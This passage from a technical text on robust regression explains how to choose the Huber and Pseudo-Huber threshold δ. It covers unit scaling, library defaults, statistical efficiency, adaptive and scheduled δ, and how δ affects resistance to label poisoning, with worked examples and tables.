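δ is in the units of the label, so changing the units without rescaling δ changes the fit. If the wind farm converts its readings from megawatts to kilowatts and leaves δ at 1, the threshold falls to a thousandth of a megawatt and the estimate is almost exactly the median. If it converts them to gigawatts instead, the threshold rises to a thousand megawatts and the estimate is the mean.

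Analysts therefore usually set δ as a multiple of the noise scale, but outliers can distort the estimate of that scale. The standard deviation of the five readings is about 40 megawatts, almost all of it due to the bad reading. Setting δ to 1.345 times this value gives an estimate of about 23.5. A safer method takes the median distance from the median, which is 1 megawatt here, and divides it by 0.6745 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. Multiplying the result by 1.345 gives a δ of about 2 and an estimate of 10.5. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) presents a method that alternates between fitting the model and refining the noise estimate.

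Common software libraries scale δ differently. XGBoost's source file *pseudo_huber.h* (2022) sets δ to 1.0 in label units by default, and PyTorch does the same for its Huber loss. The Python library scikit-learn instead adapts the threshold to the data.

| Library and method | Default | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, Pseudo-Huber | 1.0 | Label units |
| PyTorch, Huber loss | 1.0 | Label units |
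| PyTorch, smooth L1 loss | 1.0 | Label units, with the loss divided by δ |
| scikit-learn, Huber regression | 1.35 | Multiple of a noise scale estimated along with the weights |
| scikit-learn, gradient boosting with Huber loss | 0.9 | δ is the 90th percentile of the absolute residuals |

A default δ of 1 can cause trouble when labels are large numbers. If a model predicts house prices in dollars, the Pseudo-Huber loss with δ = 1 has a curvature of about 10⁻¹² at a residual of $10,000. By default, XGBoost rejects any split that leaves a branch with a total curvature below 1. If all the residuals are about this large, its trees cannot split. Rescaling the prices or raising δ solves the problem.

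When labels are small, a default δ of 1 can remove the protection. Noel and colleagues scaled labels to between 0 and 1 for three of their four tasks and added noise (of size 0.5) to 20% or 30% of the training labels. They compared the Huber loss with a "square root loss", √(r² + ε), which is the Pseudo-Huber loss with δ = √ε, divided by δ and shifted by a constant. The Huber loss had a lower test error than squared error on house prices and wine quality, but a higher one on concrete strength and on locating digits in images. The square root loss had a lower error than squared error on all four tasks. On wine quality, the root mean squared error was 0.211 for squared error, 0.199 for Huber and 0.162 for the square root loss.

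The plots in that paper use δ = 0.5 for Huber and ε = 0.01 for the square root loss, which corresponds to δ = 0.1. If the training runs used similar values, the Huber threshold was about as large as the errors the researchers added, so the Huber loss would have treated most false labels much as squared error does.

### The cost when the noise is normal

When noise is normally distributed, squared error makes the best use of the data, and limiting the influence of large residuals wastes some information. Statisticians measure this effect by efficiency, the variance of the least-squares estimate divided by the variance of the robust one.

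For a single centre and n readings, the error of the Huber estimate is approximately the sum of the pulls at the true centre divided by the number of readings in the quadratic zone. Its variance is therefore about

(average of ψ(r)²)/(nβ²)

where β is the share of readings in the quadratic zone. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and δ = 1. Then β is 0.683. Readings in the quadratic zone contribute 0.199 to the average of ψ², and the 31.7% of readings outside it, each with a squared pull of 1, contribute 0.317. The variance is 0.516/(0.683²n), or 1.107/n. Under squared error it is 1/n, so the efficiency is 1/1.107, or 90%.

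| Loss (δ in noise standard deviations) | Efficiency | Extra data needed to match least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 64% | 57% |
| Huber, δ = 0.5 | 79% | 26% |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 90% | 11% |
| Pseudo-Huber, δ = 1 | 93% | 8% |
| Huber, δ = 1.345 | 95% | 5% |

The same percentages apply to the slopes in a linear regression if the noise does not depend on the inputs. The 95% figure is why 1.345 and scikit-learn's 1.35 are popular.

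When outliers have the same effect on both fits, the Huber loss is more efficient on clean data than the Pseudo-Huber loss. Outliers affect a Huber fit with δ of about 1.56 as much as a Pseudo-Huber fit with δ = 1, and that Huber fit has an efficiency of 97%. The Pseudo-Huber loss seems more efficient when both losses use δ = 1, but outliers then affect it more.

Lower efficiency usually raises test error only slightly, because most of that error is noise that no model could predict. For a linear model with p weights, n training points and noise variance σ², the clean MSE is roughly σ²(1 + p/(n × efficiency)) when n is much larger than p. With 10 weights and 1,000 points, switching from squared loss to Huber loss with δ = σ raises the clean MSE only from 1.010σ² to 1.011σ².

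### Skewed and heavy-tailed noise

The increase in clean error can be larger when the noise is skewed, because the Huber loss then no longer estimates the mean. Suppose repair costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000, so that most repairs are cheap and a few are very expensive. With δ = $1,000, the Huber estimate approaches $841 rather than $1,000 as the number of repairs grows. This $159 bias adds 159² to the clean MSE, or 2.5% of the noise variance. Raising δ to $3,000 reduces the bias to $19.

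If the noise has the same skewed distribution at every input, only the model's constant term is wrong. If the spread of the noise grows with an input, the slope for that input is wrong too. Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, show that reaching the lowest possible Huber loss does not guarantee learning the mean. They argue that δ must depend on the sample size and on how heavy-tailed the noise is.

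The property that causes this bias also protects against false labels. If an attacker inflates 5% of the repair bills, the distribution becomes more skewed, and the Huber estimate stays low for the same reason. The loss treats a genuine $10,000 repair and a forged one the same way, so a defender has to decide whether extreme labels are more likely to be informative or false.

A Huber loss can improve accuracy even on unattacked data if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common. If a random 5% of labels have normally distributed noise ten times as large as the rest, least squares needs about 4.7 times as much data as the Huber loss with δ = 1 to estimate a centre equally well.

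*Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017) measures the benefit in simulations with 100 training points and five features. Its method sets δ according to the sample size. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true weights over 100 simulations.

| Noise | Least squares | Adaptive Huber |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.567 | 0.566 |
| Student's t, 1.5 degrees of freedom | 1.355 | 0.806 |
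| Log-normal | 8.529 | 3.917 |

The Student's t noise has infinite variance, and the log-normal noise is both skewed and heavy-tailed. The adaptive method did not increase the error with normal noise and roughly halved it in the other two cases.

Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit on real data when they predicted the level of a protein in 59 cancer cell lines from the activity of 17,924 genes. The mean absolute error was 7.64 for LASSO, 6.74 for adaptive Huber with the same kind of penalty, and 5.76 when they also capped extreme input values. Robustness therefore has no fixed effect on clean accuracy. In the 2018 neural network experiment, too, the Pseudo-Huber loss greatly reduced the clean error on the Crime data but hardly changed it on the other tasks.

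### How cross-validation can mislead

Analysts often choose δ by cross-validation. They train a model with each candidate value on part of the data, score it on the rest, and keep the value with the lowest error. This fails if the attacker has also corrupted the validation points. Suppose 10% of all labels are 100 units too high. The mean squared error is then lowest for predictions that are 10 units too high, so cross-validation tends to select a large δ, which lets the false labels pull the predictions up.

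Hammouda and colleagues reduce this risk by using the median validation error instead of the mean. On two real datasets, this gave a Huber threshold close to a published rule of thumb. The median can withstand false labels in almost half of the validation points, but it would hide a model's failure on a minority of genuine cases, such as the windiest days.

Clean validation data can also lead to a poor choice of δ. If the training data are clean too and the noise is normal, squared error is the most efficient loss function, so the search will tend to pick a δ too large to offer much protection when the operator later retrains the model on corrupted data. A defender who expects an attack should include a simulated one in the validation score or fix δ in advance at an acceptable loss of efficiency.

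*Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator* (2023) proposes a formula that estimates the out-of-sample error for each δ, and tests it with 4,000 points and 1,200 features. The formula can make tuning more convenient, but it does not estimate the error under attack.

Settings recommended by theory often depend on information the defender lacks. For example, the setting Hammouda and colleagues recommend for the Welsch loss depends on the number of outliers. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* presents a penalised Huber regression whose tuning parameters do not depend on that number.

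### Letting δ grow with the sample

Adaptive Huber regression deals with skewed noise by raising δ as data accumulate. For noise with finite variance, Sun and colleagues prove that the bias is at most proportional to the variance divided by δ. A larger δ therefore reduces the bias, while a larger sample dilutes the influence of each extreme point. In their simulations they set

δ = c · σ̂ · √(n/log n)

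where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the labels, and cross-validation chooses c from 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The theory shows that the error then falls at the usual rate of 1/√n, with large errors far less likely than under least squares. If the noise has infinite variance, the error falls more slowly. *Robust Inference via Multiplier Bootstrap* (2019) recommends a similar rate of growth but calibrates δ from the fitted residuals.

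Sun and colleagues distinguish this robustness to heavy tails from robustness to contamination. The difference matters if an attacker controls a fixed share of the labels. Suppose 1% of the labels are false and extremely high, and the rest have normal noise with standard deviation 1. Even if the defender knows the noise scale (σ̂ = 1) and sets c = 1, the false labels shift the estimate of a single centre further as the sample grows.

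| Training points | Adaptive δ | Shift, adaptive δ | Shift, δ = 1.345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 269 | 2.7 | 0.02 |

In practice it could be worse, because the false labels would also inflate the standard deviation from which the method calculates δ.

*New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (Ding, Li and Xue, 2025) bounds the error of deep networks trained with the Huber loss. The bound adds the error from limited data, the error of the best network of the chosen size, and a bias that shrinks as δ grows. Earlier work guaranteed that large errors were exponentially unlikely, but only when δ was not too large for the sample. This paper proves it for every δ above a threshold, even if the noise has infinite variance.

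That threshold is at least four times the bound on the true function's size. For noise with finite variance, it is also at least 2.8 times an upper bound on the noise standard deviation. The guarantee therefore does not cover the smaller values, such as 1.345, that limit outliers most strongly. It also assumes that the noise averages zero at every input, which an attacker who inflates labels would violate. The guarantee depends on an effective sample size, which is n divided by (DW)² log(DW) for a network with D hidden layers of W units each. With one hidden layer of 100 units, it takes about 46,000 training points to reach an effective sample size of 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error changes with δ than for predicting how large the error will be.

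### Learning the loss during training

An alternative is to let training choose the loss. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, proposes a family with a scale c, which plays the role of δ, and a shape α:

(|α − 2|/α) · [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1]

At α = 1, this loss is the Pseudo-Huber loss divided by c². As α approaches 2, it becomes squared error divided by c². When α is below 1, the gradient shrinks toward zero as residuals become large. As α approaches minus infinity, the loss becomes the Welsch loss.

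Training cannot choose α by minimising this loss alone, because lowering α never increases the loss at any residual. The search would make α as small as possible, whether or not the model fitted the data. Minimising the Huber loss over δ fails in the same way, because the loss falls to zero as δ does. Barron instead turns the loss into a probability distribution and minimises the negative log-likelihood. This adds a term that raises the penalty on small errors when α is low, so lowering α reduces the negative log-likelihood only if there are enough large errors.

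Barron used Adam to train the shape and scale together with the network's weights. In a model that generates images of faces, replacing each pixel's normal distribution with the adaptive one raised a lower bound on the log-likelihood of validation images from 8,662 to 10,240. *Adaptive Robust Kernels for Non-Linear Least Squares Problems* (2020) builds on the same family of losses.

Barron tested the method on computer vision tasks, not against attacks. It adapts to whatever errors the training data contain, including any that an attacker has planted. If an attacker adds many moderate errors, a larger c may increase the likelihood, and it would also give each of those errors more influence on the fit relative to the clean points.

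### Scheduling δ in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024) vary δ across these steps. They use a small value, δ₀, when the image is mostly noise and they expect outliers to do the most harm. They then raise δ to 1 for the final steps, which restore fine detail.

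They fine-tuned an image generator on seven small sets of pictures, after replacing up to 45% of each set with unrelated images. Their score is the similarity of the generated images to the clean pictures after training on the corrupted set, minus the same similarity after training on the clean set. A score of zero means the corruption did no harm. At 45% corruption with δ₀ = 0.1, the average over the seven sets was −0.20 for squared error, −0.21 for a constant δ of 0.1 and −0.10 for the schedule. The schedule did better than squared error on five sets and worse on two.

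The schedule helped, but the Pseudo-Huber loss with a constant δ did not. The score compares each method with its own clean version, so it doesn't measure whether a loss lowers image quality after clean training. Khrapov and colleagues also fine-tuned a speech generator on 14 voices, each mixed with a few recordings of another speaker. Average similarity to the target voice fell slightly with either loss, but the scheduled loss produced fewer very poor matches.

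An error in a software library showed how much gradient size can matter. The library's version of the Pseudo-Huber loss lacked a factor of δ. This was harmless when δ was constant, because it only rescaled the whole loss. But when δ followed a schedule, steps with a small δ got too much weight, up to ten times the correct amount for small residuals when δ₀ = 0.1, and the results were much worse.

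The corruption in these tests was a mixture of unrelated data, not an optimised attack. Khrapov and colleagues expect the method to fail if an attacker alters the entire dataset, and they did not test it against the strongest poisoning methods.

### An attacker who knows δ

Knowing δ gives the attacker no advantage in input attacks on a model with a single output, because the best attack is the same for every common loss. It can help the attacker avoid detection in label attacks, because a false label whose residual just reaches δ affects the fit as much as a wildly wrong one.

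Suppose the honest labels have normal noise with standard deviation 1, δ is 1.345, and 10% of the labels are false. The attacker can then raise the estimate of a single centre by at most 0.18, and can do so with false labels only 1.53 above the true centre. About 6% of honest labels are at least that high, so a filter for extreme labels would not find the false ones.

Squared error would do slightly better against this attack, with a shift of 0.15. If the false labels were 100 above the centre, the squared-error estimate would shift by 10, while the Huber estimate would still shift by 0.18. The Huber loss therefore limits the worst-case shift but does not protect against moderate false labels.

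When δ depends on the data, the attacker can try to raise it. Setting δ to twice the median absolute residual is fairly safe, because 10% extreme false labels raise it only from about 1.35 to 1.53 standard deviations of the noise. The 90th-percentile rule in scikit-learn's gradient boosting fails once more than 10% of the labels are false, because the percentile is then the residual of a false label. A rule based on the ordinary standard deviation can fail with a single false label.

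### How to test a choice of δ

A sound test trains the same model with a wide range of δ, from perhaps a tenth of the typical clean residual to well above the largest one, and with squared error and absolute error for comparison. The learning rate and any weight penalty need separate tuning for each δ. For large δ, the results should match those for squared error. If they don't, something other than the loss differs between the runs, such as the effective learning rate.

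For every δ, the researcher should report clean error, attacked error and prediction shift, all in the label's units. The line fitted to (−1, −1), (1, 1) and the false point (1, 11) is a simple example. The errors below are absolute errors at the clean point (1, 1), and the attack radius is 0.1.

| δ | Clean error | Prediction shift | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
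| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.35 | 2.85 |
| 6.67 or more | 3.33 | 0.43 | 3.77 |

Reducing δ from 6.67 to 1 lowers the attacked error by 3.12, but only 0.28 of that comes from a smaller prediction shift. The clean points in this example have no noise, so a smaller δ is always better. With noisy labels, the clean error would usually rise again once δ became very small.

The researcher should choose δ on validation data and keep the test data for the final comparison. Reporting results for the whole range of δ also guards against a lucky choice, which is a risk when a search keeps only the best value, as in the 2018 experiment. To check whether outliers explain an improvement, the researcher can remove the most extreme training labels and repeat the test. If the Huber loss still does better, the improvement probably has another cause. In tests of poisoned training data, the attacker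 should optimise the false points against the δ in use.

Each value of δ needs to be tested with enough random seeds, and every value should use the same seeds and data splits. With six independent runs per value, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 0.58 times the standard deviation between runs, so differences smaller than about 1.2 standard deviations could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 32 runs per value, or fewer if sharing seeds and splits makes the results for different values positively correlated.
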